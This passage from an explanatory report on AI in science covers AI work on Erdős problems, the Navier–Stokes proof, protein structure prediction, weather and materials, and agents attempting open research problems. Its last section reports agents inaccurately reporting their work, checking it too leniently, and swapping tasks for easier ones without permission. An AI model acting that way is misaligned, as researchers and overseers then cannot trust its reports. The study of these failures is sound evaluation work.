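Soon afterwards, AI systems began solving Erdős problems that really were open. By July 2026 they had made significant contributions to research mathematics on their own, including a solution to Erdős's unit distance problem, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026). On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results from Astra, a model it had not yet released. Quanta Magazine reports that three of them solved Erdős problems. But OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems Astra had tried and failed to solve, which eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* describes as the most important gap in the announcement.

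Epoch AI and Bloom designed a test that counts the failures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Bloom chose 68 conjectures from 65 of the 652 problems still unsolved on his website, looking for important and difficult ones. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. To succeed, it had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language for writing out every step of an argument. A small program called the kernel then rejects any proof in which a step doesn't follow logically.

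GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets, and its total rose to five. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each. Including the failures, the whole effort cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved.

Luck played a fairly small part in which problems Astra solved. On the five it solved at least once, 14 of its 20 attempts succeeded, while all 172 attempts on the rest failed. Astra could solve a few important open problems quite dependably, but it could not solve most of them at these budgets.

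Other attempts soon surpassed that result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, so a quarter of a list that Bloom had chosen for its difficulty was solved in about two months. OpenAI published many of these solutions in a single release. They came from a stronger model, whose attempts did not have to follow Epoch AI's rules.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

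The stronger model had already produced a more famous result. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, the company announced a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, with its viscosity taken as 1, they are:

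∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = Δu − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0

Here, u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure and f is an outside force, such as stirring. The question is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always keeps moving smoothly, or can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

Clay's official statement allows four kinds of answer, as Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains. Two would prove that smooth flow lasts forever, and the other two, which allow an outside force, would show that it can break down. OpenAI claimed the second pair. Its theorem is that a smooth force, acting in a limited region for a limited time, can make a fluid at rest blow up while the fluid's total energy stays finite. *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026) points out that the theorem does not address the unforced versions.

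If an external force is allowed, anyone can invent a flow that blows up and calculate the force needed to produce it. Normally that force blows up too, but Clay's problem requires it to stay smooth. Lei and Ren (2026) explain in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* how OpenAI's proof keeps the force smooth. The proof starts with a vortex that shrinks as it spins faster. This vortex nearly satisfies the equations but leaves an unbalanced term that grows without limit. The proof then adds rapid oscillations whose average effect on the fluid's momentum cancels that term. The oscillations introduce smaller errors, and further rounds of corrections reduce these until the remaining force is smooth even at the moment of blow-up.

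About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof for 88 hours, and writing it in Lean took another 17 hours. OpenAI had given the model all six unsolved Millennium problems, and The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying that the company hadn't expected the model to solve any.

But people had already brought the problem close to a solution. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone had expected it to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumours about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had solved a related problem with the help of AI. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had benefited from drafts that the two had kept in Codex. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents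 had seen the work before publication, and that an internal investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. Outsiders cannot check this, so it remains unclear how much Buckmaster and Alpöge's ideas contributed to the model's result.

### What the checks on Navier–Stokes established

Clay said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". It won't consider awarding a prize until a solution has been in print for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford said it was very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof.

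In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, Lei and Ren (2026) call OpenAI's work "a major advance" on the problem. They rewrote the argument for human readers in two long papers, supplying a simpler model of the vortex's core and changing some steps. This is good evidence that the construction makes sense to specialists, although both papers are preprints.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean code supports the theorem but not each step of OpenAI's paper. They found that the code and the paper differ. In one lemma, for instance, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the code needs five and reaches its weaker bound by another route. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong.

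In a simple example of this, they asked GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original proof was sound.

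### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model, grouped into 372 sets of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. If each set answers one of them, OpenAI published results on about 9% of the problems. OpenAI says that a result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

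The claims included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of efficient algorithms, and an answer to a question in operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians on the release, but the group has not endorsed the results.

Some of the manuscripts had been checked more thoroughly than others. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported at the end of November that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. The others have to be checked by people reading the argument. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and it also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. These 17 make up 2.4% of the release, but the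 share with errors is probably higher, since few people had examined the rest. Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that its own audit found it.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain possibly serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Checking may be slow, because some of the manuscripts are barely readable. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) reports that a senior mathematician tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

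### Claims from late October and November

More claims followed before mathematicians had absorbed these. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof, in every dimension, of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. It released both for experts to examine. The table shows how far the checking of three other claims had got by late November 2026.

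| Claim | Check by computer | Check by people | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics, is mathematically sound (OpenAI, October) | About 1 million lines of Lean | Five physicists confirmed that the Lean statement matches the problem | The 1,147-page written proof is unpublished |
| The Riemann hypothesis is true (Alpöge with Claude, November) | 17 million lines of Lean, accepted by several independent checkers | Lean experts certified the statement and the proof | Nobody has read the whole argument |
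| A fluid can blow up without an outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge, November) | Incomplete, because a file of numerical data is missing | None from outside the team | The result as a whole |

The Yang–Mills result covers only half of that Millennium problem. It leaves out the "mass gap", the claim that the theory predicts no massless particles. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes Edward Witten, who helped formulate the problem, as calling the proof a "very important milestone". He guesses that a proof of the mass gap is still far off, because no earlier work provides a route to it.

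The Riemann hypothesis concerns how evenly prime numbers are spread, and had been open since 1859. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks: the Lean statement had to express the hypothesis correctly, the code had to run without errors, the theorem it proved had to be that exact statement, and independent programs had to accept the proof. The first check was unusually easy because experts had already written and vetted the statement for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* says nobody outside the team had yet reported checking the statement, but the communities' certificate covers it. The same article reports that Maynard was 98% or 99% certain the proof was right.

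### Why mathematics moves fast

Automatic checking makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning, and it also makes a model's low reliability much less of a problem in use. GPT-6 Astra proved one Erdős conjecture in one of three attempts. If its chance of success was one in three, ten independent attempts would yield at least one proof 98% of the time, and Lean would identify which attempts had succeeded. Without a checker, a mathematician would have ten long arguments and no quick way to tell which was right. A success rate that Marcus would consider far too low can therefore be good enough in mathematics.

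Developers can also generate training problems in large numbers. AlphaProof practised on millions of formal statements by trying to prove or disprove each one. Nobody had to supply the solutions, because the checker could verify the proofs the system found.

Finally, mathematics needs no experiments, so a company can speed up a search by running more agents at once, as OpenAI did for Navier–Stokes. More computers would not speed up a biology experiment that depends on cells dividing.

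However, formal proofs can be much longer than ordinary ones. The solution to the unit distance problem took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem that the proof relied on. Epoch AI's test required Lean proofs, so it may have missed problems that a model could have solved in ordinary language.

### What mathematicians still supply

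Mathematicians also decide which questions to ask, build theories that connect separate results, and judge which results matter. Bloom made that last kind of judgement when he chose 68 problems out of 652. In most of the famous cases, people had posed the question long before and had often developed the methods too. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten thinks that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

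The Riemann proof was a collaboration. Alpöge says he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps that he does not yet fully understand. Someone without his training might not have started Claude in the right direction, although nobody has tested that.

There are also signs that AI is taking over some of this work. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some questions in the 722 manuscripts were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the model had probably posed them itself. OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI solution that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems. Finding a fruitful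 connection like this is part of building a theory, though it falls well short of creating a new field.

Many mathematicians also value a proof mainly for the understanding it gives them. By that standard, a proof that only a computer can follow is unfinished. But AI could learn to explain results without having a better sense than mathematicians of what is important.

### How far AI has gone, and where else it could happen

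AI has passed one level of mathematical difficulty after another, with about a year between Olympiad gold and the Navier–Stokes proof. No single measure covers both Olympiad and Millennium problems, so these results can't be used to calculate a doubling time.

On questions with known answers, models now match the specialists who write the hardest tests. On set tasks, where someone else has stated the conjecture, AI has solved problems that no mathematician who tried them had solved, across more fields than any one person could master. It still fails on most of the important open problems it attempts, as mathematicians do. Judged against what mathematicians can solve, AI has already exceeded experts at set tasks in parts of mathematics. The public evidence about research as a whole is much weaker, because companies have not shown how their models' problems were chosen or how much guidance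 people gave.

Other sciences share these conditions to very different degrees. Theoretical computer science and the mathematical side of physics share nearly all of them. Computational chemists can run simulations quickly, but simulations are approximations, and chemists may still have to check the results in a laboratory. Virology has few conjectures that a program could settle. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but only an experiment can show whether a virus satisfies those assumptions.

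## Systems built for a single task: protein structure, weather and materials

AI can sometimes predict what an experiment would find if experimenters have already recorded enough similar results. The best-known example is predicting the shape of proteins. Developers train these systems for one task on data from one field, so most are not language models. Their progress doesn't look exponential. The accuracy of protein structure prediction rose slowly for two decades, jumped within four years, and then levelled off close to the accuracy of experiments.

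### How CASP tests predictions

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists usually find the shape by experiment, for instance by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein. Protein structure prediction means working out the shape from the order of the amino acids.

*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) dates the test of this ability, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), to 1994. Every two years, its organisers collect proteins whose structures experimenters have solved, or are about to solve, but have not yet released. Teams receive only the sequences and typically have three weeks to submit predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental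 structures. Leaked answers are therefore much less of a concern than with public tests such as GPQA.

The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of a small atom.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

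GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

A prediction that places 60% of the amino acids within 1 ångström, 80% within 2, 95% within 4 and all of them within 8 scores about 84. Mohammed AlQuraishi, who builds protein-prediction systems, gives a rough guide to the scale in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). Random predictions score about 20, those with a roughly correct overall shape about 50, and those with an accurate overall shape about 70. Scores above 90 also require correct fine details, and CASP treats them as competitive with experiment because experimental structures contain errors too.

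### Twenty slow years and a jump

The first column of scores below combines figures from Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition* and AIhub's *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* (2020). The second column comes from the AIhub article alone and appears to cover only the hardest proteins, those with no known relative of similar shape.

| Round | Winning median score, all proteins | Winning score, hardest proteins |
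|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 47 | |
| 2002 | about 60 | |
| 2016 | about 60 | about 40 |
| 2018 | over 10% higher than before | below 60 |
| 2020 | 92.4 | 87.0 |

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold won the CASP protein structure prediction contest in 2018, and a redesigned system, AlphaFold 2, won in 2020. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. CASP publishes a separate series for the hardest proteins, based on the best prediction from any team. The score in that series rose from 52.9 in 2016 to 65.7 in 2018, showing the same acceleration from a higher starting point.

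The inverse of the logistic function converts these capped scores to a scale without a limit, where the winning scores of 47 in 1994, 60 in 2016 and 92.4 in 2020 become −0.1, 0.4 and 2.5. The winning teams therefore gained about 0.5 units in the 22 years to 2016 and 2.1 in the next four. At the average rate from 1994 to 2016, they would have reached AlphaFold 2's level shortly after 2100. The calculation is rough because the proteins differ in difficulty from round to round, but no plausible correction would make the growth steady.

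Protein structure prediction showed signs of faster progress before AlphaFold. CASP reports that predictions based on the known structures of related proteins improved more between 2014 and 2016 than in the preceding ten years. Researchers also became much better at predicting contacts, which are pairs of amino acids that lie far apart along the chain but close together in the folded protein. The best team's precision rose from 26.7% in 2014 to 74.4% in 2018, according to *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*.

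AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 round, but contact precision was almost unchanged at 75.1%, so someone using it as a leading indicator would have concluded that the field had stalled. The indicator failed because it measured a step in the old method. Earlier systems, as AlQuraishi describes them, condensed a set of related protein sequences into statistics about pairs of amino acids, predicted distances from those statistics, and then built a structure to match. AlphaFold 2 worked directly from the sequences, and DeepMind trained the whole process together to produce an accurate final structure.

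After the 2018 round, AlQuraishi judged in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that the first AlphaFold had made nearly two rounds' worth of progress at once, following a decade of near-stagnation and then some substantial gains. He expected a median score between 70 and 90 by 2022, and thought scores above 90 for most proteins would not come until the late 2020s. Even when he heard in 2020 that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he guessed its median was around 80.

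AlQuraishi was too pessimistic by most of a decade, though he knew the field and its data as well as almost anyone. But his forecast was about right for teams other than AlphaFold 2's. By his account, the second-best team of 2020 was roughly where he had expected the leaders to be in 2022. *Protein Structure Prediction* reports that on another measure of similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.91 and the next team 0.74. So the trend described how fast researchers were improving existing methods, but AlQuraishi wrongly assumed that no one would find a much better one.

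### What later rounds found easy and hard

Predictions of single-protein structures have improved little since 2020. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, who organise CASP, found a small gain in 2022 and almost none in 2024 (*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, 2025). They attribute this to experimental error, because predictions for most proteins already match the measured structures about as closely as the errors in those measurements allow. The number of poor predictions kept falling, and large proteins remained the main difficulty. Of the 21 structures or parts of structures on which the best prediction scored below 90, only three came from proteins with fewer than 500 amino acids.

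Progress in other categories levelled off much further below experimental accuracy. In 2022, new methods built on AlphaFold 2 almost doubled the score for contacts between chains in complexes, which are several protein chains fitted together, but progress then slowed. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading teams of 2024 predicted only slightly more than half of the complexes to high accuracy. Antibodies attached to their targets were especially hard to predict because the two have not evolved together, so their sequences hold few clues about where they touch.

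Prediction accuracy has not jumped for RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA. Deep learning did no better than older methods on the 42 RNA structures of 2024, and almost every prediction was poor unless a similar structure was already known. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is a shortage of examples. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive on which these systems train, released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

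Results were mixed for small molecules bound to proteins, which matter most for drug design. AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's 2024 system, placed them with a median error of just over 1 ångström. Researchers usually count an error under 2.5 ångströms as a success, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that a chemist choosing the next compound to make would accept more than 1. About half the predictions met that stricter standard, and the proteins tested were ones that drug companies already knew well.

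The teams did worse at predicting how strongly the molecules bind. The best agreement with experiment was 0.42 on Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings match. If there are no ties, that means ranking the stronger binder first in 71% of pairs, compared with 50% by guessing. Giving the teams the experimental structures did not help, so better structure prediction alone would probably not solve this problem.

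The organisers designed the 2026 round around these weaknesses. CASP (2026) describes a "performance plateau" in the previous round and a focus on areas "where deep learning has yet to deliver". The results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, 毛 and 杨 (2026) write that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes. The team's software runs several prediction systems and selects the best of their structures. The report relies on the supercomputing centre's own account and gives rankings without accuracy scores. These rankings don't show whether the plateau has ended, because a team can come first in a year when nobody improves.

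### Which experts the systems have passed

How AI compares with experts on protein structure depends on which experts are meant. Some predict structures using software and their own judgement. For much of the history of the CASP prediction contest, entries with human input beat fully automatic ones. In 2024 the most accurate single entry for individual proteins was automatic, which suggests that expert judgement now adds little to the software's predictions in this contest.

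The other group determines structures by experiment. CASP treats the experimental structure as correct, so no prediction can score higher than the experimenters. The evidence that AI sometimes finds what they miss is indirect. In 2020, predictions helped experimenters solve four structures and led them to correct a local error in another. In 2024, an assessor used predictions to suggest possible improvements to three experimental structures. These cases are too few to show that AI is generally more accurate than experiment, and someone still had to check the predictions against experimental data.

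General-purpose models have not acquired AlphaFold's ability to predict protein structures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes language models that design proteins using only reasoning and general coding tools. They matched or beat specialised systems at many design tasks but were clearly weak at predicting complete structures. On the 0-to-1 similarity scale, OpenAI's internal model scored 0.38 and the specialised ESMFold2 scored 0.93, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*.

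The design results are more impressive, particularly because a partner laboratory tested some of them. Of 322 small proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs, 35 showed signs of attaching to their targets. However, specialised models helped choose the candidates, so the test doesn't show that a general model can manage the whole process alone. A scientist can also give a language model access to ESMFold2, so which of the two systems has the ability may matter little for a forecast about AI as a whole.

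### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting, like protein prediction, has a long record of data and a clear right answer. Conventional forecasting software divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for air, heat and moisture, starting from the latest observations. A machine-learning model is instead trained on decades of past weather data to predict the atmosphere's next state from its current one.

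Researchers compare a new weather model with an old one by starting both forecasts from the same date and measuring their errors one day ahead, two days ahead and so on. If the new model is as accurate six days ahead as the old one is five days ahead, forecasters have gained a day of lead time. Live forecasts also test a model on data it can't have been trained on, because the weather hasn't happened yet.

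The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts now runs AI weather models operationally, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In 2025, Aardvark Weather became the first system to replace the whole conventional forecasting process with machine learning, from observations to forecast. Another system, FourCastNet 3, produces a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes, 8 to 60 times faster than earlier approaches.

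That speed saves computation but doesn't make the forecasts more accurate, and day-to-day weather is unpredictable long before the sixtieth day. Fast forecasts can still improve decisions, because a weather service can run many of them from slightly different starting points and see how often a storm appears. Record-breaking extremes are a harder test for learned models. A heatwave hotter than anything in the training data has no close precedent for the model to draw on, whereas a physics-based model applies the same equations as on any other day.

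In weather forecasting, AI competes mainly with other software. Meteorologists had relied on computer forecasts for decades before learned models arrived, and they mostly interpret the output and decide when to warn the public. A learned model that beats a physics-based one therefore replaces a calculation that computers were already doing.

### New materials

The number of predicted materials has risen sharply, but it is less clear how many useful materials have resulted. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found hundreds of thousands of new crystals predicted to be stable. At the same time, researchers at A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported that it had made dozens of predicted compounds in under three weeks. Chemists who re-examined A-Lab's X-ray data disputed that the compounds were new and argued that many were probably disordered versions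 of known materials. A-Lab's team defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do.

The dispute was possible because "a new material" is much less precisely defined than the position of an atom. A candidate has to be stable, then someone has to make it, identify what they made, and establish that nobody had made it before. AI has sped up the search for stable candidates most. Stanford HAI credits MatterGen, a later system from Microsoft, with proposing more than twice as many new and stable materials as existing methods, but chemists can't learn from a stability calculation how to make a material or whether it will be useful.

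Stanford HAI finds the same gap across the sciences: AI can propose more candidates than scientists have the resources to test. If a system proposes 100,000 candidates and a laboratory can make 500 a year, proposing ten times as many helps only if the best 500 are better. The number of predicted crystals can therefore grow exponentially for years while the number of confirmed ones rises only as fast as laboratories can make and test them.

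### Where jumps are likely

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, treat AlphaFold as the main proof of what AI can do when a problem has too many possibilities for people to search but plenty of data to learn from. They expect tasks with little data to remain hard. Stanford HAI likewise finds that the clearest breakthroughs have come in fields with good existing data.

CASP allows a rough test of this idea, because its categories share many teams, methods and rules. Single proteins and RNA both had a precise target and a blind test, but only proteins had a large archive of clean examples and a jump in accuracy. Comparing two categories cannot prove the idea, since RNA may also be harder to predict for physical reasons. Relying on structural data also has risks, because teams that had the right structures still couldn't predict binding strength.

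The blind test shows developers which methods work and lets outsiders recognise a real advance quickly, though it doesn't itself make a system more accurate. Biologists accepted AlphaFold 2's result within days. Materials science had no such test for A-Lab's compounds, so chemists argued over the X-ray data after the announcement.

But these conditions do little to predict when progress will come. Protein researchers had a public archive, an exact target and CASP throughout the decade in which they made almost no progress. They lacked a method, and the size of the archive did not determine when one would arrive. Computing power does not reliably predict which models will lead, either. Stanford HAI reports that a genomics model with 200 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, outperformed one with 40 billion.

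OpenBind, a British project launched in 2025, aims to produce 500,000 experimental structures of small molecules bound to proteins within about five years. If it succeeds, there will be far more training data by around 2030 for predicting such structures, one of CASP's weaker categories. That makes a large improvement more likely, though it might come just after the deadline.

### How jumps affect a forecast

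Progress from 2002 to 2016 did not predict the date or size of AlphaFold 2's advance, and the rapid progress of 2018–2020 was an equally poor guide to what followed. In 2020 AlQuraishi argued that the core scientific problem was solved and that extensions such as predicting protein complexes had become engineering problems, though possibly very hard ones. He more tentatively said the same of predicting proteins that switch between several shapes. Predictions of complexes improved greatly two years later, but by 2024 their progress had slowed, and predictions for shape-switching proteins were still mostly poor.

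For a field like this, it may be better to estimate the chance of a jump each year than a growth rate. Suppose that chance is 10% in a given field. The probability of at least one jump in four years is then:

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

If the jumps were independent, the probability of at least one among ten such fields in the same period would be about 98%. They aren't quite independent, because a new method can spread from one field to another, as AlphaFold's did from single proteins to complexes, and a shortage of laboratory data can hold several fields back at once. The 10% is only an illustration, since there have been too few jumps to estimate a rate. Still, the calculation shows why someone can be nearly sure that AI will make a sudden advance in some science by December 2030 while thinking it unlikely in any particular one.

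## Whole research projects and laboratory work

AlphaFold can predict a protein's structure, but someone still has to decide which protein is worth studying, plan experiments around it and judge whether the results hold up. The three views differ most on this kind of work. People who extrapolate METR's trend expect AI to complete whole projects well before 2030, while those who distrust test scores expect it to fail in ways that tests don't detect. Studies of whole projects mostly support the second group about today's systems, but they are weaker evidence about 2030 because the best systems improved a good deal during 2026 alone.

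### Set tasks taken from real research

Stanford HAI reports that AI models do much better at answering questions than at longer tasks. On ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions, the best models outscore human chemists on average. On PaperArena, where agents combine text, figures and data from several scientific papers, the best agent scored 38.8% and PhD experts scored 83.5%. *PaperArena* (2025) reports that accuracy fell to 18.5% on the harder questions. Models scored about 17% on BixBench, which uses real bioinformatics data, and less than 20% on ReplicationBench, which asks them to reproduce whole astrophysics papers.

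These scores come from models that were at least a year old by December 2026, and the 17% and 20% have no human baseline. Older agents also did much better at some parts of research than others. Ai2's *AstaBench* found that understanding the literature was their most mature skill, while no agent scored above 34% on data analysis.

A more recent test, *CompMat-Bench* (2026), suggests that the agents lack the practical knowledge of experienced researchers. Its 94 tasks come from 15 published studies that simulated materials on computers. Fixed rules mark the answers, so the scores don't depend on another AI's opinion. The agents missed anomalies in their own results that an experienced researcher would have spotted. Agents built on different models also had the same gaps in unwritten knowledge of how the software behaves, so comparing their answers would not reliably expose the mistakes.

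### Fifteen open problems from US laboratories

In all these tests, someone already knew the answer, but *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on problems that nobody had solved. The study, led from Carnegie Mellon University, recruited ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories. They supplied 15 follow-ups to their own papers that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. The problems came from fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and computational chemistry, and an agent could carry out all the work in code. About half were exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum method can tolerate before its output fails.

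Each of nine agents received the original paper with its code and data, a description of the new direction, and the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. The agents could use the internet and powerful computers, and had no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers restarted it up to five times, each time asking it to check whether its work was complete. The agent then submitted a paper with its code and logs.

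An AI judge checked whether each paper reported the work honestly, whether the submission was complete, and whether it met the scientist's conditions for success. None of the 135 papers passed all three checks. Of these, 114 failed the honesty check, and only one paper, by GPT-6 Astra, passed both the honesty and completeness checks. The table gives the results for the six agents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

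| Agent | Integrity conditions met | Scientific and completeness conditions met | Papers passing the integrity check | Papers meeting at least 90% of success conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 | 2 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60% | 67% | 0 | 0 |
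| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65% | 60% | 0 | 0 |

The other three agents, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, met between 44% and 53% of the scientific and completeness conditions.

The headline result is zero partly because a paper had to meet every condition to pass. If a problem had 30 independent conditions and an agent had an 84% chance of meeting each, it would meet all 30 only about once in 200 attempts. Many failures also concerned record-keeping. Of the 135 papers, 128 lacked adequate files, such as a timestamped plan written before the experiments. Fewer papers, 83, missed the scientific targets, and the other 52 failed for other reasons.

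Some of those targets may also be impossible to reach. Nobody had pursued these directions before, so nobody knew whether, for instance, a new method could match an old one with half the data. A scientist could write an honest paper about failing to do so and still miss the target. But even an impossible target would not excuse the integrity failures, because an agent can report its work accurately whatever it finds.

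The study has no human baseline either. The scientists set the standard, but nobody asked a postdoctoral researcher to attempt the same 15 problems and be graded by the same judge. The study therefore shows that agents fall short of the scientists' standard, but not how far they fall short of what scientists would achieve.

### How far to trust the AI judge

The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the models being tested. It marked each paper four times, and a condition counted as met only if at least three of the four markings agreed that it was. To test the judge, Lee and colleagues gave the scientists three anonymous papers on their own problems, written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They then split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms and compared these with the judge's verdicts.

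| What the scientists assessed | Criticisms | Share covered by the marking conditions | Agreement on the covered criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper achieved the stated goal | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| Major weaknesses a reviewer would raise | 133 | 97% | 80% |
| Quality and impact compared with the original paper | 73 | 89% | 69% |

(The percentages are averages over papers.)

The judge was reliable on the stated goal but less so on scientific quality. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without showing how that work motivated the new method. The judge had praised the same passages for making the comparisons the conditions required.

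This comparison treats the scientists' criticisms as correct, so it measures how often the judge missed a fault that a scientist saw. It doesn't measure how often the judge found faults where there were none, which matters more when almost every paper fails. The scientists' three questions also didn't cover whether the papers matched the logs, which the integrity check did.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, partly filled that gap by marking 30 of the papers again with a model from a different company. The second judge ranked the companies' agents in the same order, which makes it less likely that GPT-6 Astra did well only because it was judging its own work. But the second judge passed twice as many papers on integrity. If the same held for the full set, 42 papers would pass instead of 21, and more than two-thirds would still fail.

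They also traced 256 numerical claims by hand in 18 of the papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. Checks for deliberate cheating, such as typing in a result instead of computing it, almost never found any. "Fabrication" is therefore too strong a word for most of the false numbers, but they still mislead readers who rely on them.

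People make such errors too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a check of roughly 250,000 statistical results in psychology, which found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. That check was much narrower than the integrity check, so the failure rates aren't directly comparable. Still, the result suggests that many papers written by people would fail if one wrong number were enough to fail a paper.

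### Where the projects went wrong

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to find out why the agents failed. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, had planned to test four types of function in two settings but scheduled them in only one. It then wrote a program that checked the completed experiments against this faulty schedule. The program reported 41 out of 41 complete, although four planned experiments were missing, and the agent relied on that report in its later reviews.

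In 34 runs, the agent noticed a problem but did not go back to solve it. GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method did worse than the existing one on all three additional materials it tested. After substantial attempts to improve the method, it wrote the paper anyway and reported the shortfall. In 21 runs, the agent replaced the task with an easier one without permission.

More time would probably not have helped much. The agents had no time limit, but GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted only 1.3 hours, according to Inc. Russia. DeepSeek V4 Pro's median run lasted 19.5 hours, and its papers were much worse. When Lee and colleagues compared runs by the same agent, longer runs were no better than shorter ones.

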